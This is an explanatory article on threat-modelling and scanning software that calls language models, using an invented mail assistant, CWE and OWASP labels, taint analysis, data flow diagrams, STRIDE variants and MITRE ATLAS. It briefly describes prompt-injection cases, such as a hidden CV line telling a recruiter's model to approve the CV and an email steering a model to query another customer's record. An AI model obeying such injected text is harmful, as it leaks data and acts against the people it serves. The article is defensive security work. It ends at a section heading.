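# Scanning and threat-modelling software that integrates generative AI for trust-boundary and data-usage failures

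## How software uses a generative model, and what can go wrong at its boundaries

An LLM-integrated application is software whose code calls a large language model (LLM) and uses the reply. The model writes its reply one piece at a time, each time producing a likely continuation of the text so far. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to their models over the internet, so a developer can add one to a product with a few lines of code. Support desks use such applications to draft answers, and recruiters use them to score applicants.

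Security engineers have long used two methods to find faults before attackers do. Threat modelling works through a system's design to list what could go wrong and what to do about it. Static analysis examines source code without running it. Engineers developed both for deterministic code, which does the same thing every time it gets the same input. A generative model's reply to the same prompt can vary, and nobody can predict the reply from the source code. It is therefore unclear how far tools built for deterministic code can detect failures that depend on how a model behaves.

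*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 198 works on attacks and defences and finds that LLM-based systems inherit the threats of common software and add new ones. An insecure file upload, for example, is just as dangerous in an application that uses a model as in one that doesn't. The newer threats arise where ordinary code passes text to the model and receives text back.

### From template to reply

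Developers usually write a prompt template once and let the program complete it for each request. Mao, He and Chen (2025), in *From Prompts to Templates*, define a prompt template as fixed text combined with placeholders that the program fills with values at run time. They extracted 2,163 templates from open-source applications, including some from Uber and Microsoft. One of their examples instructs the model to act as a music recommender and answer in JSON, a text format that programs can parse. It has a single placeholder for what the listener wants.

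Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, write the whole operation as a formula:

o = M(T[p₁, …, pₙ])

Here T is the template, p₁ to pₙ are the values in its placeholders, M is the model and o is the output. The formula shows that the model receives the developer's instructions and the run-time values as one text, which is easy to miss in code. Many providers let a developer mark some parts as instructions and others as user input, but the model processes those marks as text too.

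The program can then show the output to a person as prose, parse it as structured data to read a field such as a category or score, or run it as code or a database query. It can also treat the output as a tool call, which is a model's request that the program run a named function with arguments the model chose. In all these cases, ordinary code acts on what the model wrote, and the model itself executes nothing. Xu and colleagues point out that the output's form matters as much as its content. A dangerous command in a paragraph of prose is only text, but it may run if it is the argument of a tool call.

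### A mail assistant with six flows

An invented system makes this concrete. A company runs a mail assistant that answers customers' emails. When an email arrives, the program looks up the sender in the customer database, puts the email and the record into a prompt, and sends the prompt to a model that another company hosts. If the model needs more facts, such as the status of an order, its output contains a database query. The program runs the query and adds the result to a new prompt. At the end the model drafts an answer and the program sends it. Data moves along six flows:

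1. A customer's email enters the prompt.
2. The customer's database record enters the prompt.
3. The prompt goes to an outside model provider.
4. The model's output becomes a database query.
5. The model's output becomes an outgoing email.
6. The program writes the prompt and the reply to a log.

A trust boundary is a line in a system where data or control passes between parts that are trusted to different degrees. Analysts using threat-modelling methods such as STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat, pay special attention to these lines, and every flow in the mail assistant crosses one. The email can come from anyone, and it goes into the same prompt as the company's instructions. The customer's record moves from a database with access controls into the prompt, which has none. The prompt then leaves the company. The model's output, which no employee has read, becomes a database command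 or a letter in the company's name. People are most likely to forget the boundary at the log, even though an engineer with no right to open the customer database may well be able to read the logs.

### Three kinds of failure

**Untrusted text steers the model.** This failure begins with the customer's email (flow 1). Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the application, and indirect when the application processes a document, email or web page that contains it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the CV.

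The comparison in that title is with SQL injection, a much older attack. An attacker types part of a command in SQL, the usual database language, into a field meant for a name or a number, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which fixes the command first and passes the values separately, so that no value can become a command. David C argues that a model has no place for such a separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can make injection harder by marking the untrusted text or training the model to give it less weight, but David C expects that they may never eliminate injection.

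If that is right, the useful question is what a successful injection could do. David C endorses a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, once a stranger's email is in the mail assistant's prompt, the assistant may look up only that stranger's orders.

**The program trusts the model's output too far.** The fault is in the code that runs after the model call, where output becomes a query (flow 4) or an email (flow 5). *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces a family of vulnerabilities to developers who pass model output to sensitive operations without checking it. Injection is one way to exploit such code, but the code is unsafe even without an attack, because a model can produce a destructive query by mistake.

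Most of the remedies are familiar. In *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, advises developers to treat the model like any other user and to put its output into parameterised queries. Parameterised queries work well when the model supplies only a value, such as an order number, but help much less when it writes the entire query, because there is no fixed command for the value to slot into. The developer then needs a guard, meaning code that restricts the sensitive operation, such as a read-only database account or an allowlist of permitted queries.

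**The application uses sensitive data beyond its purpose.** Suppose a customer asks when a parcel will arrive. The program copies the full customer record, including payment history, into the prompt (flow 2), sends it to the provider (flow 3), and keeps a copy in the log for a year (flow 6). This is a data-usage violation, even though no attacker is involved and the model's answer may be perfect. A data-usage violation is use or disclosure of data beyond the permitted purpose, recipient or amount. A scanner would have trouble detecting it because the code runs as written, and the permission it exceeds is in a privacy notice or a contract.

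One incident can combine all of these. An attacker sends an email containing instructions that the model follows, the model writes a query for another customer's record, the program runs it, and the attacker receives the record in the answer. Fixing only the prompt would still leave the program able to run an unsafe query after another attack or a mistake.

### The standard labels

Security teams file faults under shared labels so that a scanner alert and a customer's bug report can refer to the same kind of fault. The standard catalogue of software weaknesses is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which the American non-profit MITRE maintains.

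MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the label for untrusted input in prompts, gives the example of a small program that asks a model to explain the difference between two catalogue numbers. An attacker adds an instruction after the second number, and the model follows it. MITRE's fix is a pattern check that accepts only well-formed numbers. This is a good fix for that program because catalogue numbers have a fixed format, but a customer's email does not. MITRE also rates sanitizing user input as highly effective in general, which is hard to reconcile with David C's view. For free text, David C's view is more convincing, since an attacker can phrase an instruction in countless ways, some of which will look like an ordinary complaint. MITRE cautions that indirect injection, or sensitive information that a developer accidentally puts into a prompt, may have a different root cause and need a different label.

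CWE-1426 covers programs that fail to validate a generative model's output. In *CWE-1426*, MITRE discourages people from using this category for real vulnerabilities and recommends looking for an older underlying weakness, such as CWE-94 (code injection) if the program executes the output, or CWE-116 if it fails to encode output that needs encoding. MITRE observes that many reported "prompt injection" cases look like ordinary injection in which the hostile input arrives through the model. It compares them to second-order SQL injection, where the attacker's text passes through an intermediate store before reaching the query.

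MITRE draws the comparison with SQL injection that David C calls dangerous, but the two positions conflict less than they seem to because they concern different boundaries. The comparison fits the boundary between the model's output and the database, where many of the defences against SQL injection still work, but it doesn't fit the boundary between the customer's email and the model.

No comparable label exists for using data beyond its purpose. MITRE's *CWE VIEW* of weaknesses in AI products, new in April 2026, has 17 entries, none of which concerns purpose. Four are specific to AI: the two above, one for inputs doctored to fool automated recognition, and one for badly chosen model settings. CWE-532, an older entry outside that view, covers sensitive information in log files and fits part of flow 6, but a team that wants to record "we sent the provider more than the task needed" has to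 make up its own label.

The other common reference is OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of risks. The current edition, published in August 2026, keeps the ten categories of the 2025 edition but renames one and reorders most of them (OWASP, 2026).

| 2026 | Risk | 2025 rank | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt injection | 1 | Input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
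| LLM02 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Confidential data that gets out through an unauthorized channel |
| LLM03 | Excessive agency | 6 | More functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs |
| LLM04 | Supply chain | 3 | Compromised third-party models, data and components |
| LLM05 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Tampering with training or fine-tuning that alters a model's behaviour |
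| LLM06 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Uncontrolled use that runs up costs or blocks the service |
| LLM07 | Misinformation | 9 | Wrong but credible output that influences a decision or an action |
| LLM08 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Leaks of system prompts, tool descriptions and other text not meant for users |
| LLM09 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Flaws in the search layer that fetches documents for the model |
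| LLM10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Output that reaches other components without adequate checks |

In the mail assistant, LLM01 applies to the incoming email and LLM10 to the outgoing query and letter. LLM03 applies if the assistant's database account has more permissions than it needs to answer mail. LLM02 is the closest match for misused data, though not an exact one. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP defines LLM02 in terms of an unauthorized channel, and a provider under contract is an authorized channel. Sending the provider forty fields when two would be enough might therefore fall outside the definition.

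The ranking should be treated with some caution. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that a vote among practitioners carries three quarters of the weight, and a collection of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases carries the rest. On the incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That may be right, and labelling could also play a part, because a case that began with an injected email and ended in a rogue query may be recorded as plain SQL injection. The CWE labels are little help in counting cases, because the vulnerability database GCVE has 19 entries under CWE-1427 and three under CWE-1426.

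### Following data through code, and scoring the result

The static method closest to these problems is taint analysis, which tracks whether data from an untrusted or sensitive origin (the source) can reach an operation where it does harm (the sink). A check in between that makes the data safe is called a sanitizer. In a web shop, the source might be a search box, the sink a database query, and the sanitizer a function that rejects anything except letters and digits. The analyser raises an alarm if it finds a path from source to sink with no sanitizer on it.

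In the mail assistant, the natural source is the incoming email and the natural sink is the database query, with the model call between them. An analyser traces data through an ordinary function by reading its code or using a dataflow summary, a rule specifying which inputs can affect the output. No code describes what happens inside a model call. *Sightline* (2026) describes the two usual workarounds. Some analyses treat the output as opaque, which cuts off every flow through the call, so the path from email to query disappears. Others taint the whole output, so even the one-word reply "complaint" counts as carrying the customer's payment history, and logging it triggers an alarm.

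He and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by starting the trace later, with the model's output as the source. Their tool found 27 of 35 known vulnerabilities, a recall of 77.1%, though judging a scanner also requires other measures.

Suppose the mail assistant's code contains 10 faults. A scanner raises 8 alarms, of which 6 point to real faults and 2 are false.

- Precision, the share of alarms that are right, is 6/8, or 75%.
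- Recall, the share of real faults found, is 6/10, or 60%.
- F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 67%.

A scanner with 60% precision and 75% recall would have the same F1. A team might reasonably prefer or reject it, depending on whether missed faults or hours wasted on false alarms are the bigger problem.

Measuring recall also requires a full list of the real faults. In deterministic code, a careful reviewer can at least determine whether a given path exists. But whether an email can make the model write a harmful query may depend on the template's wording, the model's version and chance. MITRE therefore recommends running the same test several times, and testing again whenever the model changes. A fault that appears in one run out of fifty, on an earlier version of the model, is hard to record in a list of known vulnerabilities.

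## Finding the AI components and drawing the data flow diagram

The work starts with an inventory, because nobody can analyse a component they don't know about. The inventory should list every model call, prompt template, tool the model can request and log that holds prompts. It should also list retrieval stores (document collections the program searches for text to add to a prompt) and servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. One developer could write this list from memory for the mail assistant, but a company with hundreds of code repositories needs a scanner.

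### Searching the code

The simplest scanners match names against a list. Harsh Parandekar's *Lintai*, an experimental tool, parses source code and tags calls to known AI libraries, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Trusera's *ai-bom* also looks for model names and providers' internet addresses, which helps when a developer sends a plain web request without a library. Name matching misses anything that isn't on the list, which probably includes a library released last week.

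Aliases also make calls to a model hard to find. A developer may store the connection to a model in a variable called `helper`, and every later call then mentions only `helper`. The tool that Schneider and Scandariato (2023) describe in *Automatic Extraction of Security-Rich Dataflow Diagrams for Microservice Applications written in Java* searches for a known class name, finds the name the developer gave to an object of that class, and then searches for that name together with known commands. In their example, the search starts from a password-encoding class, finds an object called "encoder", and ends at the line where the program encodes a password. The same steps should work for a model connection.

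Model calls are harder to find when companies wrap them in their own functions, which they often do to handle errors in one place or switch providers easily. A name search then finds one model call in a product that may have twenty AI features, each with its own prompt and data. Lintai traces callers across files, to a depth that the user sets. Cisco's *AI BOM*, an inventory scanner, lets a team register its wrappers in a configuration file, but this depends on somebody remembering them. Schneider and Scandariato concede that their keyword search doesn't automatically recognise functions that a company wrote entirely itself, and argue that nobody should write security functions that way. That is fair for encryption, but wrapping model calls is ordinary good practice.

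Scanners also read dependency manifests, the files that list the outside packages a program needs. Manifests are quick to check, but they show only that a program can load a package, not which code uses it or with what data. The model's name is often in a configuration file or an environment variable (a setting the program reads when it starts). Cisco's scanner reads manifests for seven languages and looks up environment variables in five of those languages. Its rules for detecting agents and MCP servers work only on Python.

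Even a perfect reading of the repository can miss the model if requests go through a gateway, an internal service that forwards them to different model providers. The application's code may contain only the gateway's address and a label such as "fast-model". The gateway's settings determine which company receives the customer's email, and another team can change them without changing the application, so the inventory has to cover the gateway's configuration too.

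Tools are hard to list for a similar reason. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) points out that agent frameworks let developers expose a function to the model in many ways, including decorators, registration calls and factories. A scanner needs a rule for each. With MCP, the application may not learn which tools exist until it connects to the server. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) argues that listing such a server as an installed package isn't enough, because its tool names, descriptions and parameters directly affect what the model does. A team can save the tool list that each server sends and compare it with the previous one, though this requires running the application or at least connecting to the server.

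Some scanners now use a model to fill these gaps. In Cisco's tool, fixed rules propose candidates, then an LLM confirms or removes each one and looks for components the rules missed. The LLM may well find an unusual wrapper that no list contains. But it can also remove a real model call from the inventory, and two scans of the same code may give different results. Cisco warns that a slow model can time out and leave the user with only the rule-based results, without any notice. The tool includes a command that measures precision and recall against a list of known components, which is worth running on a repository the team has inventoried by hand.

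### What goes into an AI bill of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components. An AI bill of materials adds components such as models, datasets and prompts. Some generators describe the model more than the application around it. For example, *AIGen* (2026) works from the records of MLflow, a system for managing machine-learning projects, and *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) studies inventories of models on a public sharing site. The mail assistant's company doesn't train models, so it mostly needs to know where its own code calls a model and what data the code sends.

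The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum contents for such a document in May 2026. Two of the elements cover more than a list of parts. "System data flow" describes how data moves between components and to outside services. "System data usage" describes how the system processes data, including what the model's interface logs and whether anyone uses the data to improve the model. A code scanner can help identify the data flows, but details such as whether a provider keeps prompts for thirty days have to come from the contract and the provider's documentation.

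The company's own prompt logs are easy to overlook as well. Cisco's tool has 30 component types, and none is a log; the nearest is "observability", meaning monitoring tools. A search for AI-related names will miss an ordinary line of code that writes the prompt to a file, so someone has to check what happens to each prompt after the program builds it.

The inventory's entry for the model may also be less exact than it looks. For ordinary files, an inventory can include a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that companies using closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude cannot obtain hashes of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They can record the model's name and version, but have to trust the provider not to change the model without changing either.

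### From inventory to diagram

A data flow diagram shows a system's processes, data stores and outside parties, and the flows between them. Many of the shapes come from the inventory. A retrieval store or a log becomes a data store, and a tool becomes a process. The arrows come from the code that connects them. *Checking Threat Modeling Data Flow Diagrams for Implementation Conformance and Security* (Abi-Antoun, Wang and Torr, 2006) warns that diagrams drawn informally may leave out some of the program's entry points.

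Schneider and Scandariato's tool, Code2DFD, extracts a data flow diagram from the code of a microservice application, which consists of many small programs, called services, that communicate with each other. Code2DFD reads deployment files to find the services, then runs 43 extractors, each of which looks for signs of one technology, such as a database connection or a message queue. It links every item in the diagram to the file and line that justify it.

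Code2DFD's developers tested it against diagrams they had drawn by hand of 17 open-source applications, ten of which they set aside until the tool was finished. On those ten, its precision was 93% and its recall 85%. Recall for security labels, such as whether a service checks authorization, was 75%. On the application where it did worst, the tool found only 65% of all items. Some errors were arrows pointing the wrong way, which matters a lot when tracing who receives the data. Two older tools found 58% and 15% of the services, outside parties and flows in the applications they could process, compared with 88% for Code2DFD. All the test applications were small or medium-sized Java programs, because drawing a large one by hand would have taken too long.

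Code2DFD's diagrams can be too coarse for AI software because the smallest process they show is a whole service. The mail assistant could easily be one service. The diagram would then show data going from the assistant to the provider and to the database. It would not show the flow that most needs checking, from the model's output to the database query, because that flow is inside the assistant.

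*AgentFlow* (2026) works at a finer scale. It builds a graph from an agent program's code, with separate nodes for agents, prompts, models, tools and memory, and produces a bill of materials by listing everything that connects to each agent. It can also report a prompt, an agent and a sensitive tool together if the prompt can influence the agent, the agent can run the tool, and the influenced text may enter the tool's arguments. In the mail assistant, this should pick out the path from the customer's email to the database query. People still have to add the trust boundaries, since code rarely records who trusts whom.

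Other projects start from documents. Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025), in *ThreMoLIA*, propose building the diagram of an LLM-integrated application from its design documents and requirements, but have so far reported only a small trial with an old version of ChatGPT. The paper on *xDECAF* (2026), a tool that checks security rules on data flow diagrams, mentions ongoing work on deriving diagrams from written requirements with LLMs. Such diagrams can be useful before any code exists. Afterwards, they show what the team meant to build, and won't include a wrapper that someone added last month. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering Diagrams* (2026), a review of research on two common kinds of software diagram, found only a few studies that use LLMs to turn source code into diagrams.

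### Do diagrams help analysts?

Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024), in *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*, had 24 master's students analyse two microservice applications, one with a data flow diagram and one without. The students had the source code and a short description for both. They answered six questions, such as which services a given service connects to and whether it encrypts those connections. They scored an average of 6.75 out of 9 with the diagram and 4.79 without it, a 41% improvement, and took about the same time.

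The students also had to point to the code that proved each answer, and the diagram made no significant difference to how well they did this. Students who regularly used the links from the diagram to the code did about four times as well at this as the others. They chose to use the links, so they may already have been more careful, but the result is still a good reason to prefer tools that record a file and line for every item.

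Schneider and colleagues identify a harder problem: a diagram doesn't show which security checks are missing from a program. If a flow has no "authorization" label, either the program has no such check or the extractor overlooked it. With a recall of 75% for security labels, the extractor will often have overlooked it.

A larger experiment was less encouraging. Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, gave 98 students a list of real and made-up threats and asked them to tell which were which. When students also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages, they considered the data flow diagram more useful, but it did not significantly improve their judgements. According to Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented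 Systems*, the experiment suggests that written descriptions of the system and the threats are sometimes more useful than the diagram.

The two results are compatible because the tasks were different. A diagram more or less shows which services are connected. But whether a threat is real often depends on details the diagram leaves out, such as what a database account is allowed to do, so it makes sense to write these next to it. AWS's *Threat modeling your generative AI workload to evaluate security risk* recommends a diagram that follows each request to its response, along with written assumptions about how people will use the system and how the model will interact with its other parts. For the mail assistant, one such assumption is that the sender's address identifies the customer. A colleague who reads it may notice that it's false, because anyone can forge a sender's address.

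### The mail assistant's diagram

The mail assistant has two outside parties, the customer and the model provider, and two data stores, the customer database and the log. Its own code forms two processes, a prompt builder that fills in the template and a reply handler that acts on the model's output. The table keeps the numbers of the six flows and adds two return flows that are easy to leave out of a plain list.

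| Flow | From | To | What moves | Boundary it crosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer | Prompt builder | Email | From the public into the company |
| 2 | Customer database | Prompt builder | Customer's record | From a store with access controls into text without any |
| 3 | Prompt builder | Model provider | Whole prompt | Out of the company |
| 3, return | Model provider | Reply handler | Model's output | Back into the company |
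| 4 | Reply handler | Customer database | Query | From text nobody has reviewed to a database command |
| 4, return | Customer database | Prompt builder | Query result | Same as flow 2 |
| 5 | Reply handler | Customer | Answer | From the company to the public |
| 6 | Both processes | Log | Prompt and reply | From people who may see customer data to people who may read logs |

The return of flow 4 creates a loop because the model's output determines which data enters the next prompt. An email that steers the first reply can therefore also determine what the model reads next.

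### Which side of the boundary is the model on?

The table places the model outside the company, but published methods differ on this. Schneider and Scandariato treat software as an outside party if the code calls it but the company doesn't deploy it. Under that rule, a hosted model is outside, but it would be inside if the company ran it on its own servers. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues drew the LLM components of a small company's email system as ordinary processes, even though the company used a hosted model.

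Where the model runs matters for confidentiality because it determines whether the prompt leaves the company. It makes no difference to prompt injection, because a stranger's email can steer a model on the company's own servers just as well as one in a provider's data centre.

An analyst might place the model inside the trust boundary because the company chose it, has a contract for it and wrote its instructions. But the model's output then reaches the reply handler and the database without crossing a boundary. Analysts look hardest at boundaries, so they are likely to overlook flow 4, one of the most dangerous in the system.

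If the diagram places the model outside the trust boundary, every reply counts as untrusted input and needs a check. This fits OWASP's advice to treat the model like any other user. The drawback is that a call that sorts the company's own press releases gets the same treatment as one that reads strangers' emails. It also leaves open which user the model should count as, which matters because a customer and an administrator have very different permissions.

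**As trusted as its least trusted text.** The third option sets the level separately for each call. In the notation of Xu and colleagues, where the output o comes from a template T with the values p₁ to pₙ, the rule is:

trust(o) ≤ min(trust(T), trust(p₁), …, trust(pₙ))

Suppose text from staff has trust level 2, text from a verified customer has level 1, and text from an unknown sender has level 0. If a prompt combines the company's template (2), a database record (2) and a stranger's email (0), the output has level 0 at most. This is an upper bound because a model can write a destructive query by mistake even when all its text comes from staff. David C's rule about lowering a model's privileges follows the same logic.

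Nearly every prompt in the mail assistant contains a customer's email, so the level is almost always low and the assistant can't do much on its own. This seems to be the right result, though some may object that it is too restrictive. If the company wants the assistant to issue refunds, a person or a guard should approve them.

A more serious objection is that the rule requires knowing where every piece of text came from. The database record may include a delivery note that a customer typed, in which case level 2 is too high. An MCP server can add instructions to the prompt at runtime. If the inventory misses such text, the minimum is too high and the output gets permissions it shouldn't have.

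The rule also covers only trust. For secrecy, unless there is evidence to the contrary, the output is as secret as the most secret text in the prompt. An answer to a stranger can therefore have both the lowest trust and the highest secrecy, which is when an injected instruction can leak data.

Combining two of the options is probably best. Drawing the model outside the boundary ensures somebody examines every reply, and the least-trusted-text rule determines what the reply may do. AWS's *Threat modeling for generative AI applications* advises teams to decide first how much autonomy the model will have, and then where the system will check identity and permissions. AWS also recommends keeping the data for those checks out of the prompt. In the mail assistant, the program should verify the customer's identity itself and limit the database account to that customer's orders, whatever query the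 model writes. If it can't verify the sender, the account should return no customer data, but the assistant can still answer questions about opening hours.

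## Listing the threats at each trust boundary

Once the diagram is finished, someone has to go through it and list what could go wrong at each point. A checklist helps because people working from memory may think only of attacks they have read about recently. STRIDE, developed at Microsoft, is one of the most widely used checklists.

### STRIDE, element by element

The name is made up of the initials of six kinds of threat. In the mail assistant they could look like this:

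- Spoofing is pretending to be someone else. A stranger writes from a forged address and gets a customer's order history.
- Tampering is changing data or code without permission. Someone edits the prompt template.
- Repudiation is denying an action when nobody can prove it happened. A customer denies having cancelled an order, and the log has no trace of the email.
- Information disclosure is letting data reach someone who shouldn't have it. An engineer reads payment details in the log.
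- Denial of service is making a system unavailable. Thousands of long emails use up the month's budget for model calls.
- Elevation of privilege is doing something one has no right to do. A customer gets the assistant to run a command reserved for administrators.

STRIDE-per-element is a version of STRIDE that checks each type of element in the diagram only for the threats that apply to it. The analyst checks outside parties for spoofing and repudiation, and data flows for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. Data stores get the same three checks as flows plus repudiation, and processes get all six STRIDE checks. The mail assistant has two outside parties, two stores, two processes and eight flows, counting the return flows, so a full pass takes 48 checks. In *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2025) preferred this version to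 STRIDE-per-interaction, which examines a flow together with its sender and receiver, because it ties each threat to one component.

### Two flows of the mail assistant

Flow 1 brings the customer's email into the prompt, and flow 4 turns the model's output into a database query. Three checks apply to each.

| Threat | Flow 1: email enters the prompt | Flow 4: output becomes a query |
|---|---|---|
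| Tampering | Someone alters the email on its way to the company | Someone alters the query on its way to the database |
| Information disclosure | Someone reads the email on its way | Someone reads the query, which may contain a customer's name |
| Denial of service | A flood of emails overloads the assistant | One very slow query overloads the database |

These threats are real, and encryption and rate limits help against them. But the table omits prompt injection and the query for another customer's record. Encryption doesn't stop either one, because nothing is altered in transit. The malicious email arrives exactly as its sender wrote it, and the harmful query reaches the database exactly as the model wrote it.

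Checking the two ends of each flow helps somewhat. The spoofing check on the customer should reveal the forged address. The elevation-of-privilege check on the reply handler could reveal the query for someone else's record, but only if the analyst asks what an email could make the model write. Analysts who already know about prompt injection can fit it into STRIDE, but its six category names won't suggest the threat to those who don't.

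The list of threats also depends on whether the model is drawn as a process or as an outside party. Nagaraja and Bahsi ran the model on the organisation's own servers and drew it as a process, so they applied all six checks to it. They say they would have drawn a hosted model as an outside party, with spoofing and repudiation as the main threats. The mail assistant uses a hosted model, so an analyst following that rule would not check the model itself for tampering, the category in which Nagaraja and Bahsi place prompt injection.

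Some failures don't fit STRIDE, which describes what an attacker might do. When the model writes a destructive query by mistake, there is no attacker. Data-usage violations often don't involve one either, and privacy methods such as LINDDUN suit them better.

### Methods adapted to AI

Several newer methods try to supply the missing hints. They differ mainly in where the analyst starts.

The lightest method is to add a second checklist. *PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) keeps STRIDE for the whole system and adds eight threats for the parts that call a model: prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphization, non-explainability, training issues, over-reliance, missing security engineering and biases. The analyst checks each LLM component for every item. Shostack means the items as prompts for thought, so it doesn't matter if a threat fits two of them or none.

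In flow 4, "hallucination" should lead the analyst to list the destructive query that nobody intended, and "over-reliance" the fact that the program runs it unchecked. "Anthropomorphization" covers another common mistake. A developer who writes "never reveal other customers' data" in the template may expect the model to obey as an employee would, and so leave out the guard. Shostack also suggests asking which data the model can access and where that data could end up, which is the closest PHANTOM-B comes to covering data-usage violations. PHANTOM-B deliberately offers no remedies, and Shostack reports no test of how well it works.

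*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) takes another approach, keeping the six STRIDE letters but changing what they mean. It is separate from an earlier method of the same name by Mauri and Damiani. Spoofing becomes impersonating a trusted model service, tampering becomes poisoning the training data or the model, and repudiation becomes losing track of where an output came from. Information disclosure becomes recovering training data by querying the model, denial of service becomes exhausting its computing resources, and elevation of privilege becomes getting around its safety training. The analyst maps the data flows, marks the "probabilistic trust boundaries", and checks each one against the new list. The analyst then builds attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into steps, and finally chooses remedies based on risk scores.

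The new meanings are narrower than the original STRIDE ones. The mail assistant's most likely leak is a customer record that the program itself put in the prompt, which can leak without anyone recovering training data. Forging a sender's address doesn't involve impersonating a model service either. A team that used only the new list could miss both threats, so it would need the original STRIDE as well.

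*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) describes a seven-step process for using ThreatFinderAI, which starts from assets, the things worth protecting. The user chooses a key asset and a security goal, then draws the system with a set of 72 shapes for things such as prompts and training data. The tool reads the assets from the drawing and looks up matching threats in three catalogues. The user picks the relevant threats, looks up remedies, and can estimate the remaining risk in money.

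In a case study, a law firm considered having a hosted model draft objection letters. The key asset was customer data, and the goal was to keep it confidential. The tool suggested six threats to that data, and three remained after the user filtered out those that arise only when developing a model: sensitive data leaking through the prompt, sensitive data in the output, and theft from the existing customer database. The first corresponds to flow 3 of the mail assistant, which plain STRIDE handles badly. The remedies included anonymising the prompt, having someone review each letter, and logging input and output. Unless the log keeps only the anonymised version, it is a new store of sensitive text, so the user should add it to the diagram and run the analysis again.

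Von der Assen and colleagues also had seven people without security expertise analyse a healthcare platform for which four experts had listed 44 threats. Four of the seven, including a pharmacist, found all the relevant ones. But the tool's own list of 96 threats contained everything the experts had found, so a participant could have done the same by accepting every suggestion. Nobody did the task without the tool, so it's hard to say how much it helped.

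The AI-as-a-Service framework also starts with assets. According to Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, it sorts them into data, model, environment and process, and lists STRIDE threats and remedies for each group.

Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss (2024) argue in *ADMIn* that starting from assets suits developers and vendors better than organisations that only use AI software. Their method starts from known attacks. The analyst draws the process of building the software, from preparing data through training to deployment, removes the steps that don't apply, and matches the rest against a catalogue of attacks on data, models and inputs. The mail assistant's company trains no models, so it can remove most of the steps and is left mainly with attacks on inputs: prompt injection, denial of service, evasion (input written so that the model misclassifies it) and interception.

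For agents, which choose their own next steps, the Cloud Security Alliance has published MAESTRO. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) applies MAESTRO to a network-monitoring agent and describes it as layered and centred on the agent. It argues that STRIDE cannot follow a threat through an agent's memory, planning and use of tools. That seems too strong, since an analyst can draw memory as a data store and a planner as a process, as Nagaraja and Bahsi did. But listing threats separately for each shape does make it hard to see an attack that passes through five shapes in a row.

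Attack graphs address this more directly. *ATAG* (2025) encodes an application's components and known weaknesses as logical facts and rules, and a program uses these to work out the possible chains of attack. One of its two test systems was an automated email responder, much like the mail assistant.

### Looking threats up in MITRE ATLAS

Several of these methods rely on ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It groups attacks by tactic (the attacker's goal at that stage, such as getting in or taking data out) and by technique (how the attacker achieves it). MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies as of September 2025.

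ATLAS contains no procedure for examining a system, so the analyst needs a diagram and a list of suspected threats before using it. In the process Jedrzejewski and colleagues describe, the analyst draws the diagram, identifies threats with STRIDE or the OWASP list, and then looks up each threat in ATLAS for the attacker's tactics and for remedies. For flow 1, the analyst would look up indirect prompt injection and write the relevant techniques and mitigations next to the arrow on the diagram.

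Each technique also has a maturity level, which indicates how good the evidence for it is. "Feasible", for example, means the technique has worked in a research setting. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that users can now filter by maturity and that MITRE updates the catalogue every month. A project with outside companies has contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. Because the catalogue keeps changing, it makes sense to record the ATLAS version on the threat model and repeat the lookup from time to time.

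The catalogue is also useful after an incident. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to ATLAS techniques. It then looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers depend on. A defence against one of these could stop several attacks.

ATLAS has been weaker on what happens after the model replies. When Nagaraja and Bahsi compared it with the OWASP list in October 2024, they found no direct equivalent in ATLAS for insecure output handling, excessive agency or over-reliance. This is probably because ATLAS records what attackers do, whereas these are mistakes by developers and users. The agent techniques MITRE has added since may have narrowed the gap.

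### Three methods on one company's system

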